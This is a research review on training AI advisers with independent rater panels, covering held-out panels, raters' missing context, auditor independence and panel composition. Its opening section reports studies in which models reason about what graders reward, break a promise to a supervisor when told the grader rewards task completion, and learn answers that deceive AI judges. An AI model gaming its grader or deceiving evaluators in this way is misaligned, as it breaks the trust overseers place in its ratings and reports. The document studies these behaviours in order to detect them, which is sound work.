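In the studies so far, a model could learn by trial and error what raters reward. Recent models sometimes reason about what raters will reward. If the chief executive's adviser did this, it could work out what a panel of bankers would probably approve of without any past ratings of merger advice. That would weaken the protection that anonymous raters offer.

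Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

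The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions. To check the method, the researchers built three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each had learned to please.

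Models don't always put such reasoning into words. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model mentioned grading.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning about grading and oversight had increased during o3's training and had partly survived later alignment training. In a test with an impossible coding task, such reasoning appeared in 62.1% of samples before the alignment training and 58.3% after. In another test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations, it appeared in about 0.03% of replies.

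The evidence is strongest for coding and for alignment tests, where automated graders are common and models can often find clues about them. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may attend to its grader in one setting and not in another. None of these studies involved an adviser whose answers went to a human panel. Still, leading models can now reason about their graders, and a developer who trains a model on a panel's ratings should check whether it does so.

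### How to find out whether it has happened

The most useful check is a held-out panel, a second group of raters whose scores are never used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a version for AI raters. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers track the gap between the two scores, along with the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects.

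A developer could do the same with people. Suppose the training panel's average rating of merger advice rises from 3.5 to 4.3 while a held-out panel's rises from 3.5 to 3.8. Only 0.3 of the 0.8-point improvement has carried over to the held-out panel. If the gap keeps growing, the adviser is probably learning the training panel's tastes.

The held-out panel has to differ from the first in ways that help it catch what the first missed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a rubric made a model's medical answers cover more ground but meet fewer of the criteria that physicians had written. The measured loss on those criteria was 8.2 points with a judge from the same model family as the training judge, and 28.1 points with a judge from another family. Likewise, more bankers from the same firms would be a weak check on a panel of bankers, and people who have run companies after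 a merger would be a better one, especially if they had more time and could read the accounts.

Even an unrelated judge can miss the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small models against AI judges that reason before giving a score. The models learned a way of answering that deceived both those judges and a judge from another developer that had played no part in training. Answering this way, one small model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative writing test. Agreement between two panels is therefore reassuring only if they are unlikely to have the same weakness.

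For this reason a developer also needs some cases with known answers. It could write fictional mergers with a serious debt hidden in the accounts, and count how often the adviser finds the debt and reports it plainly. Some should be cases where the panel's usual approach gives the wrong answer, for example where delay is the most dangerous choice. An adviser that has learned the panel's habits will recommend caution there too.

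The developer could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by giving two copies of the adviser opposite beliefs about whether the panel favours bold or cautious advice. Both copies would get the same facts about the merger, so any consistent difference between their recommendations would have to come from those beliefs.

A held-out panel loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of the adviser are equally good, and the panel's average rating for each has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The highest-scoring version will look about 0.19 points better than it is. If the developer builds the next adviser from that version and repeats the process, the panel has become part of training, and the developer will need new raters to check the result.

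## What can a panel not know about the person advised?

A held-out panel can detect when an adviser has learned the first panel's tastes, but both panels usually read the same few lines of text. If a chief executive asks about a merger and doesn't mention that her main lender wants it, neither panel can take that into account.

Rating is context-blind when raters judge advice without information about the person who will act on it, and context-aware when they have that information. The raters' missing information is a separate problem from hidden context in pooled ratings, which is unavailable to the reward model, and from adviser actions that evaluators can't see.

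### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Most obviously, a panel may not know all the relevant facts. The chief executive might not mention how much cash her company has, an illness that will force her to step down within a year, or a confidential plan to sell a division. Any of these could change what good advice is. If the company can't get its next loan without the merger, paying 20% too much may be better than going bankrupt. If so, a panel that rewards a blunt "don't sign" would be rewarding bad advice.

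Panellists could know all the facts and still not know the goals of the person advised or how much risk she will accept. Suppose a merger has a 90% chance of gaining her company $50 million and a 10% chance of losing it $200 million. The average result is a $25 million gain, so a panellist who goes by averages will favour the merger. Someone who cares most about keeping a family firm alive could reasonably refuse, because a $200 million loss would bankrupt it.

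The panel also doesn't know what she has already tried. Advice to negotiate a lower price looks sensible and will probably score well, but it is useless if she has asked twice and the rival has threatened to walk away.

Panellists don't see what happens after the advice. They rate a reply within minutes or days, while a merger can take years to succeed or fail. They also don't see whether the person advised showed a warning about the merger to her board. She will eventually find out how the merger went, but a thumbs-up clicked straight after reading the reply can't reflect that either.

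### Identical answers for different people

The best measurements concern facts about the person. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a safety rating changes when the rater learns who is asking. An AI model turned Reddit posts into 48 general questions about health and money, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them without knowing anything about the user.

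The team then asked people who said they worked in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health, family and technical literacy. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to ask for help.

OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular clients. The table gives the range of average scores across the three advisers.

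| What the rater knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 4.98–5.08 | 4.62–5.04 |
| Profile of a low-vulnerability user | 5.12–5.36 | 5.36–5.76 |
| Profile of a medium-vulnerability user | 4.01–4.54 | 4.36–4.90 |
| Profile of a high-vulnerability user | 2.82–3.03 | 2.86–3.22 |

Scores for the same answers fell from about 5 (safe) to about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users, and rose slightly for users with plenty of resources. The context-blind rater therefore seemed to rate for an average person rather than being lenient across the board. A panel that imagines an average company could likewise be too relaxed about the merger if the chief executive's reserves are nearly gone, and too strict if they are ample.

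One invented client was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. She asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The AI told her to eat a bit less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist every fortnight, and it mentioned disordered eating only in the last line of its answer. This advice is reasonable for many adults, but it could trigger a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder.

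Another example from Kempermann and colleagues is less convincing. A single father earning $18,000 a year, with no savings and $3,500 of high-interest card debt, asked what to do with a small inheritance. The team criticises the answer for suggesting he put the money in a savings account while he decided, because his debt cost far more than savings would earn. But the answer's next step was to pay off expensive debt, so following all of it would have done little more than delay the repayment. The team also worried that terms such as "CD ladders" would overwhelm him and stop him from acting. They may be right, but the rater could only guess what he would do after reading the answer.

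The size of the fall is uncertain for two reasons. The instructions let o3 score an answer one point lower than the other rules implied if the user was highly vulnerable, and one point higher if the user had strong resources. This adjustment could explain up to half of the two-point fall and most of the rise. Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts.

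### Why telling the adviser more did not close the gap

People usually tell an adviser something about themselves, so the missing profile might matter less. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic to rank the 14 factors by how likely they were to mention each one. Ten professionals per topic ranked the same factors by importance for safe advice. The team added the top one, three or five details to each question, collected new answers, and had o3 rate them with and without the full profile.

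On average, the users' top five factors included 4.5 of the professionals' top five for health and 3.75 for finance, so people expected to mention most of what professionals wanted to know. But including five details in the question narrowed the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users only from about 1.8 points to 0.8 in finance, and from a little over 2 points to about 1.4 in health.

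Part of the explanation is that nine factors were still missing, and these clients were vulnerable because of how their problems combined. Nobody's top five for finance included technical literacy or the client's social network. The single father would probably have mentioned his debt but not that he avoids complicated apps. An adviser can also receive a detail and fail to act on it, for example by noting that someone has no savings and then giving the usual investment advice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no adviser received all 14 factors.

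Some of the remaining gap may not come from missing information. For a highly vulnerable client, o3 could still take off the extra point however well the answer suited them. The researchers also seem to have averaged the absolute differences between the two ratings, which can leave a gap even when the ratings agree on average. For medium-vulnerability users asking Gemini about money, the gap was 0.71 points before any disclosure, although the average ratings differed by only 0.26.

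The rankings record what people thought they would disclose, and a real user might say less or more. The chief executive would probably give the merger price and her company's debts. She might not think to mention that none of her directors has ever opposed her, and she may have promised the lender not to reveal its condition.

### Real conversations and what came before them

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied how often this problem arises with real users rather than invented clients. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on almost the same scale Kempermann and colleagues used. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. Rated without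 the user's history, roughly one conversation in five was high-risk.

For 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier chat. Another AI model compiled a profile from the earlier chats, and Gemini rated the replies again with the profile included. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9%, with increases of 13.4 to 16.6 percentage points across the four countries.

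Out of every 100 of these conversations, Gemini first rated 29 as high-risk and 71 as safer. When given the history, it moved about 18 of the 71 (one in four) into the high-risk group and fewer than 3 of the 29 out of it. Random variation between two ratings would not normally be so lopsided. But the figures cover only 427 people, whose conversations were already riskier than the rest before the history was added, so they don't show that a quarter of all apparently safe health advice is dangerous.

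Ratings changed most for advice about fitness and lifestyle, which had looked among the safest. The share rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country. One reply recommended heavy compound exercises, which work several muscle groups at once, to someone who wanted to tone up. Gemini rated it 6, then 1 after being told that the person had had surgery on the small intestine. Another reply, which encouraged someone to grow closer to a relative, scored 7 until the profile showed that the relative had abused the person in childhood.

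A careful reader would not have noticed a problem in either reply. A developer who sends only obviously medical questions to an expert panel would therefore miss many of the cases where the person's history matters most. The chief executive might ask for help with a cheerful announcement to staff, which looks harmless unless the panel knows that the lender hasn't yet approved the terms.

The history raised Gemini's ratings of how likely harm was by 0.55 to 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, but its ratings of how severe the harm would be by only 0.32 to 0.39. This makes sense, because a rater can tell that a hernia would be serious without knowing that this person's surgery puts them at risk of one.

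Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the rule that allowed an extra point either way. They defend it by noting that the separate scales for likelihood, severity and safeguards had no such rule, and that all three moved towards greater risk. Changes on these scales accounted for 87.5% of the variation in how much the overall score changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scales are not independent evidence, because the same model produced all the scores together after being told to look for vulnerabilities in the profile.

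### Would human raters react in the same way?

Both studies used AI raters, and neither tested whether a human panel's ratings would fall as far. They might fall less, because a doctor who reads a question about losing weight may think of eating disorders without being told, and mark down an answer that mentions them only at the end. The context-blind rating would then start lower, and seeing the profile would lower it less.

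Human panellists might also use a profile less thoroughly than an AI model does, especially after reading dozens of files that day. But an AI rater told to consider every possible vulnerability may find danger in almost any life story. One of the two researchers read 128 conversations that Gemini had rated high-risk without the history, and found a concrete fault in each. That check doesn't cover the ratings that changed when Gemini had the history.

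The HealthBench physicians disagreed more about conversations that lacked context. This suggests that missing facts matter to human experts too, but not that experts rate unsuitable advice too highly. A direct test would give one group of human experts the answers alone and another group the same answers with profiles. It would also need to measure sycophancy, since both of these studies rated safety.

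### How well people judge for someone else

Researchers know more about how well people can work out another person's feelings and wishes. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six outsiders then labelled each post. Three shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

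The researchers scored the outsiders with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a rater finds the emotions the author named without adding others. Outsiders similar to the author averaged 0.32, dissimilar ones 0.28 and AI models 0.40. Telling the AI models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. A panel of people who resemble the chief executive might understand her slightly better, but telling raters her age and background would add little.

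Explicit words helped much more. Outsiders did well when a post said "thank you" or "happy", but badly on a post that introduced a pet dove, which its owner had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. If the chief executive is afraid of losing her job, a panel will probably not notice unless she says so. Still, choosing among 28 labels is hard, and a panel could often judge advice well without naming the person's exact feelings.

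Medicine provides a closer comparison for goals and tolerance for risk. When a patient can't communicate, a relative or other surrogate often has to choose as the patient would have. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want for a hypothetical illness, then ask the surrogates to predict the answers.

Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better than those who hadn't. If surrogates get about a third of these choices wrong, strangers who read only a short question can hardly expect to know what its writer wants.

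Later studies found similar results. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research on dementia and found accuracy between 33% and 100%, with a median of 71%. In Switzerland, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared 667 older people's beliefs about their partners' wishes with what the partners had said. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% were right. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. These people were right more often than the others, but many were overconfident.

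The Swiss couples were better at judging whether something mattered to their partners than how much it mattered. Respondents rated how important 11 aspects of dying, such as avoiding pain or not being a burden, were to their partner. On average, they matched the partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the 11, but were right on 8.6 about whether the partner considered the aspect important at all. Panellists might similarly guess that the chief executive cares about jobs, but not how much profit she would give up to save them.

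Percentages like these need the same correction for chance as agreement between raters. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* studied 200 patient-surrogate pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted correctly for 192 patients, or 96%, but kappa was only 0.18. Because 195 of the patients wanted the drug, a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right more often than the surrogates.

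This result partly supports using panels, since outsiders who know the usual answer can do as well as someone close to the person when most people want the same thing. But that knowledge fails when the person's position is unusual, such as that of a chief executive whose lender has secretly made a merger a condition of its loan.

### Why the panel should not simply predict her choice

Lack of information is only one reason surrogates make mistakes. Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors come from surrogates' own attitudes to risk, even when they are trying to follow their partner's wishes. A panel of cautious lawyers could know that the chief executive accepts a 10% chance of ruin and still mark down advice that carries that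 risk, and more information about her would not correct this.

Clear instructions might help panellists judge as the person advised would. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, an earlier review found that relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. Without such an instruction, panellists may judge by what they think is good for the person. The article also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

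But a panel that follows the surrogates' instruction too literally will bring sycophancy back. The chief executive will most likely choose to sign, and she would most like to hear praise. Panellists who predicted this perfectly and rated accordingly would reproduce the approval signal they were hired to replace. They should therefore accept her goals and her limits on risk, such as her requirement that the company survive, but judge for themselves whether the merger meets them. That includes checking her claim that the price is fair.

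The comparison with surrogates has limits. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that over 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life, and the patients were imagining illnesses they didn't have. Business goals may be easier to convey, because an executive, unlike an unconscious patient, can answer questions and say how large a loss the company could survive.

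### A brief, a profile or a conversation

The simplest remedy is for the person advised to write a brief for the panel. The chief executive could list the company's cash and debts, the lender's condition, the largest loss she would accept and her failed attempts to lower the price. She could cover most of what the panel doesn't know in a page, except what will happen afterwards.

Telling a panel more about the person advised puts that person's privacy at serious risk. A patient's brief might contain a diagnosis that they haven't told their family. Panellists who learn about a lender's financial condition could leak the information or trade shares on it. Confidentiality agreements reduce that danger, but they also limit who can serve, and a small group of approved insiders may share more biases than a varied panel.

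A brief can also pass the principal's slant on to the raters. Suppose she writes, "The board is fully behind the deal and we expect savings of $40 million a year." Panellists may then treat the savings as a fact and mark down a reply that questions them. She could mislead them without lying, just by leaving out the two directors who had doubts. The panel would still be independent in that it gains nothing from pleasing her, but it would be judging the merger from her account.

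A developer can reduce the slant in a brief by asking the person advised for facts and documents instead of arguments. The loan agreement, for example, is better evidence of the condition the lender set than her description of it. Panellists could also rate the replies before and after reading the brief, and state which fact changed their mind. This would help show whether a rating changed because of a relevant fact, such as the loan depending on the merger, or because she sounded confident. For a few important cases, a sceptical colleague could write a second brief from the same documents, so that the developer can check whether the ratings depend on who wrote the brief.

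If a profile were assembled from records or past conversations, the principal would not have to write it and would have less control over what it said about her, but it could still be wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used profiles so noisy that they warned Gemini about repetitions, contradictions and inaccuracies. Even official records can misstate what people want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' files matched their expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time.

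Having an AI model guess what is missing from a profile may make matters worse. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, considers a proposal to train a model on a patient's digital records to predict the patient's choices. If the records contain evidence of what the patient wanted, people can read it directly. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. A profile stating that the chief executive "accepts moderate risk" should therefore show where she said so.

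Deciding what a profile should include is also hard. The professionals in Kempermann and colleagues' study agreed closely about which factors mattered for advice on debt, with a score of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For advice on substance use and other risky habits, the score was 0.15. A developer who can't tell which facts will matter may be tempted to collect all of them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that such profiles could enable surveillance, and suggest keeping them on the user's device, letting them expire or leaving them under the user's control. A human panel couldn't see a profile that never leaves the device, but an AI rater running there could use it.

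Panellists could instead question the person advised before they rate. That person would reveal less than in a full profile, because panellists ask only for what they need, and would find it harder to maintain a slanted account. A banker might ask whether the lender would accept another way of raising money, a question the chief executive's brief had not addressed. But panellists can ask only about what they suspect. They would not have asked about the small intestine of the person who wanted to tone up unless they already asked everyone about surgery.

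Research on surrogates modestly supports asking questions. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted more accurately after listening to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. The evidence on ordinary conversations between patient and surrogate is mixed. In one study of 300 pairs, accuracy was higher when the pair had talked in detail about end-of-life care, but in another of 2,750 couples, such discussions did not reduce errors. Perhaps an interviewer draws out things that couples assume they already know. Interviews take time, though, so a developer could conduct them for only a small share of the comparisons used in training.

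### Profiles and AI raters

AI raters could read long profiles cheaply, but the profiles might make them more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 AI models with a one-paragraph description of the user placed directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different user had little effect, so merely adding a paragraph about a person did not cause the increase.

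In that experiment, the Meta team tested models that were answering invented users, not rating answers written for those users. It doesn't prove that AI raters would become more sycophantic after reading a profile, and it is no evidence about people. But it gives developers reason to check, because an AI rater that has just read why the chief executive believes in the merger might become more willing to accept a reply that agrees with her.

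The effect weakened but didn't disappear when a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message. A more practical precaution may be to give AI raters her circumstances and goals without her opinions of the deal. The Meta team didn't test that, but a developer could by having the same AI rater score replies with no profile, with facts only, and with facts and opinions. If the score for praise rises only when the opinions are included, the developer should leave them out.

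### What the adviser knew

Giving the panel more information than the adviser had creates a further problem. Kempermann and colleagues told their rater that the adviser knew nothing about the user's background, and the rater still scored the answer by how well it suited that user. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but training on these scores would penalise an adviser for failing to guess the user's background. The adviser might learn to treat everyone as highly vulnerable and give a chief executive with ample reserves warnings meant for someone close to bankruptcy.

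As with the company's unknown cash reserves, it would be better for the adviser to learn to ask for the missing facts. In the inheritance case, the adviser invited the user to share his debts and savings only after a long list of instructions. Panellists could give more credit when the adviser asks for the decisive fact first. They would also need to mark down needless questions, or the adviser would learn to ask everyone too many.

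The opposite mismatch arises when the adviser has access to earlier conversations and the panel sees only the latest one. If ChatGPT had taken the intestinal surgery into account and advised against heavy lifting, a panel unaware of the surgery might have found the reply oddly timid and preferred the dangerous one. Training on that preference would teach the adviser to ignore relevant information from earlier conversations. If an adviser has a memory, raters therefore need to see at least the parts that shaped the reply.

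A developer could do much of the training without any real person's private information by inventing people seeking advice, each with a complete file, as Kempermann and colleagues did. The panel could read the whole file, while the adviser would see only what such a person would plausibly disclose. Panellists could then reward replies that ask for the missing facts. Invented files contain only the circumstances that their writers thought of, so the developer would still need some real cases, from people who agree to share them and to report later what happened.

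## Who chooses the panel, and what should the person advised still decide?

Panellists depend on somebody for their fees and their next assignment. If they lose work whenever they mark down advice the chief executive likes, showing them her loan agreement won't help much. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from auditors, who have the same problem.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

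Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that might pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system.

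Under these rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the college staff's readings earned a bonus.

The old system had produced very unreliable reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. The table shows how often airborne particle readings fell just under the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

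| Who took the reading | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 73% | 39% |
| The engineering colleges | 19% | 14% |

At plants that chose their auditor, 59% of the colleges' readings were over the particle limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Assigned auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did, so some false reporting continued.

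Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. A developer whose panel gives suspiciously high ratings may likewise need to change how it hires raters more than which raters it hires.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, for example by cutting off their electricity. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them. Similarly,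 a panel's ratings will improve an adviser only if the developer trains on them even when customers would prefer something else.

### What carries over to raters

Random assignment and flat pay would be easy to copy, and the company that benefits can still provide the money. In Gujarat, where software has assigned auditors since 2015, J-PAL reports that plants continue to pay a fixed price for their audits. They can't choose the auditor or pay more for a more favourable report. The fee also has to cover the time panellists need to read the accounts, or they will have to guess.

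Copying only these two features would be risky, because Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package and can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

The checks on auditors are the hardest part to transfer to advice panels. A college can check an auditor's reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether a warning about a merger was good advice. If the developer paid panellists for agreeing with a second panel, they would earn most by guessing that panel's opinion, as Prendergast's analyst does with her manager's. It would be safer to base any bonus on planted cases with known answers. In Gujarat, the pollution that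 auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although the researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing.

AI companies still mostly choose who checks them. In December 2026, six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord behind the pledge doesn't define who may do the assessments or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter rules, but the omission still matters. These auditors will examine safety controls rather than individual pieces of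 advice, but a developer that recruits its own panel to rate advice, as OpenAI did with the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers, could also keep rehiring the raters whose verdicts suit it.

### Raters for powerful people

The problem is worse when the person advised has power over the raters. Suppose a developer builds an AI adviser for a head of government. Raters appointed by the leader's office will owe it their posts, and civil servants depend on it for promotion. Opposition politicians don't depend on the leader's office, but they may gain if the advice is bad.

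Formal independence may not be enough to protect evaluators from pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Such requests need not change any verdict, but evaluators may hesitate to displease an office they report to.

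A chief executive answers to a board, which could appoint the raters through a committee she doesn't sit on. But a sole owner can replace the board too. For sole owners and heads of government, it's probably safest if nobody picks individual raters. Professional bodies could maintain a pool of qualified people, and software could draw names from it. For a head of government, the governing party and the opposition might each strike a few names first, as lawyers do with jurors.

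Who can overrule the raters matters as much as who chooses them. India's national audit rules of 2025 assign auditors at random and bar those with ties to a project. But according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, when an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, with the reasons recorded in writing. That may be sensible for factories, but if the government were receiving the advice, the same rule would give the recipient the final word on the rating.

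Raters who know that the advice is for a president might defer to what the president seems to want or, if they dislike the president, reward whatever goes against it. There is little direct evidence about either reaction, but information that should be irrelevant can change experts' verdicts. In a study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, experienced anaesthesiologists judged pairs of cases with identical care and different outcomes. They were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the patient had suffered severe, irreversible injury. The study varied outcomes rather than identities, so it supports hiding the name of the person advised only by analogy. A developer could test for deference by telling half the panel who the advice is for and comparing the two halves' scores.

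### How membership changes the verdict

Even when panelists are drawn at random, someone must decide who belongs in the pool. Medical researchers have studied this with panels that rate whether a procedure suits a given kind of patient, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, re-examined a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. The three vascular surgeons on the panel, who perform the operation, rated its appropriateness 5.1 on average across 782 kinds of case, while the other six doctors rated it 4.5. The two groups' average ratings of whether surgery was necessary were 6.8 and 5.8.

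Differences of this size may not change a panel's overall average much. If the panel had had six surgeons and three other doctors, and the new members had rated like the old ones, the average for appropriateness would have been 4.9 instead of 4.7. But an average over hundreds of cases can hide much larger splits on some cases. Herrin and colleagues concluded that the split explained why the panel's ratings differed markedly from the recommendations of the surgeons' own societies.

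Surgeons might overrate an operation they earn money from, or they might know better than others what it can achieve. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 American doctors when patients should have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. In uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated it more appropriate than other cardiologists did, so training in cardiology alone can't explain the differences in ratings. Doctors at hospitals that offered heart surgery also gave higher ratings in these cases, and doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, which have reason to limit costs, gave lower ones. Financial interest could explain this pattern, but so could the habits that doctors pick up at work.

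Ayanian and colleagues also found that a panel of nine experts came within one point of the surveyed doctors' median on 17 of the 20 questions. So a well-mixed panel can be representative even though professional background can influence individual raters. For the merger, a developer might combine bankers who earn fees from deals with people who have run companies after a merger, and record the scores by profession so that the average doesn't hide a disagreement between the two groups.

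Even then, chance affects the standard a panel sets. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, drew three nine-member panels for each of two procedures from the same lists of nominated experts and gave them the same scenarios. For one of the two, restoring blood flow to the heart, the panels agreed on whether treatment was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. When the researchers applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the proportion of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, which suggests that one panel's standard rejected about twice as many as another's. A developer who uses only one panel may therefore be training the adviser on judgments that another panel drawn from the same experts would not share.

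### The objection from authority

The panel's members have no right to decide what the merger is for, however fairly the developer chooses them. A panellist may know far more about prices and loans than the chief executive, but the chief executive is responsible to shareholders for the company's aims. If she would accept a lower profit to keep a factory open in the town where the company began, bankers on the panel who find this sentimental may mark down replies that take it seriously.

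An adviser trained on their ratings could learn to steer the chief executive against the factory without arguing against it, by opening with its losses and never mentioning its skilled workforce. She would believe that she was making her own decision, even though strangers' values had determined what she knew about it. This is a serious drawback of replacing her ratings. It would be worse for a head of government, because voters chose the government but not the panel. A single panel might also influence advice to thousands of people and push them all in the same direction.

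But her authority over the company's aims doesn't extend to the facts. She can decide that the factory is worth $5 million a year to her, but whether the merger's price is fair doesn't depend on what she wants. Panellists can judge whether a reply gets the price right, includes the main reasons against the plan and makes clear what is unknown, without choosing her aims for her.

People who want advice may care about this distinction themselves. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third used the person's values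 to argue for the opposite option, and participants chose this adviser most often, in 40% of selections.

This suggests that an adviser can share someone's aims, recommend an option they don't favour and still be welcome. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire rather than using each person's actual wishes. The dilemmas also weren't the participants' own, so they may not have felt contradicted. The chief executive would feel contradicted because she has already announced her decision.

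Candour is harder to separate from aims when panellists must decide what a reply should mention. Suppose the merger would eliminate 400 jobs, and the chief executive asks only whether the price is fair. One reply discusses only the price, another adds a sentence about the jobs, and a third opens with the jobs and returns to them three times. A panellist who cares about employment might think the first reply lacks candour, while a colleague who agrees on every fact might see any mention of jobs as a lecture.

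Her stated aims partly settle this. If she has promised her staff no redundancies, an adviser who leaves out the job losses is withholding a decisive fact. If she has said that shareholders come first, an adviser who keeps returning to the job losses is trying to change her priorities. If she has said nothing about employees, the adviser could mention the job losses once and ask whether they affect her decision.

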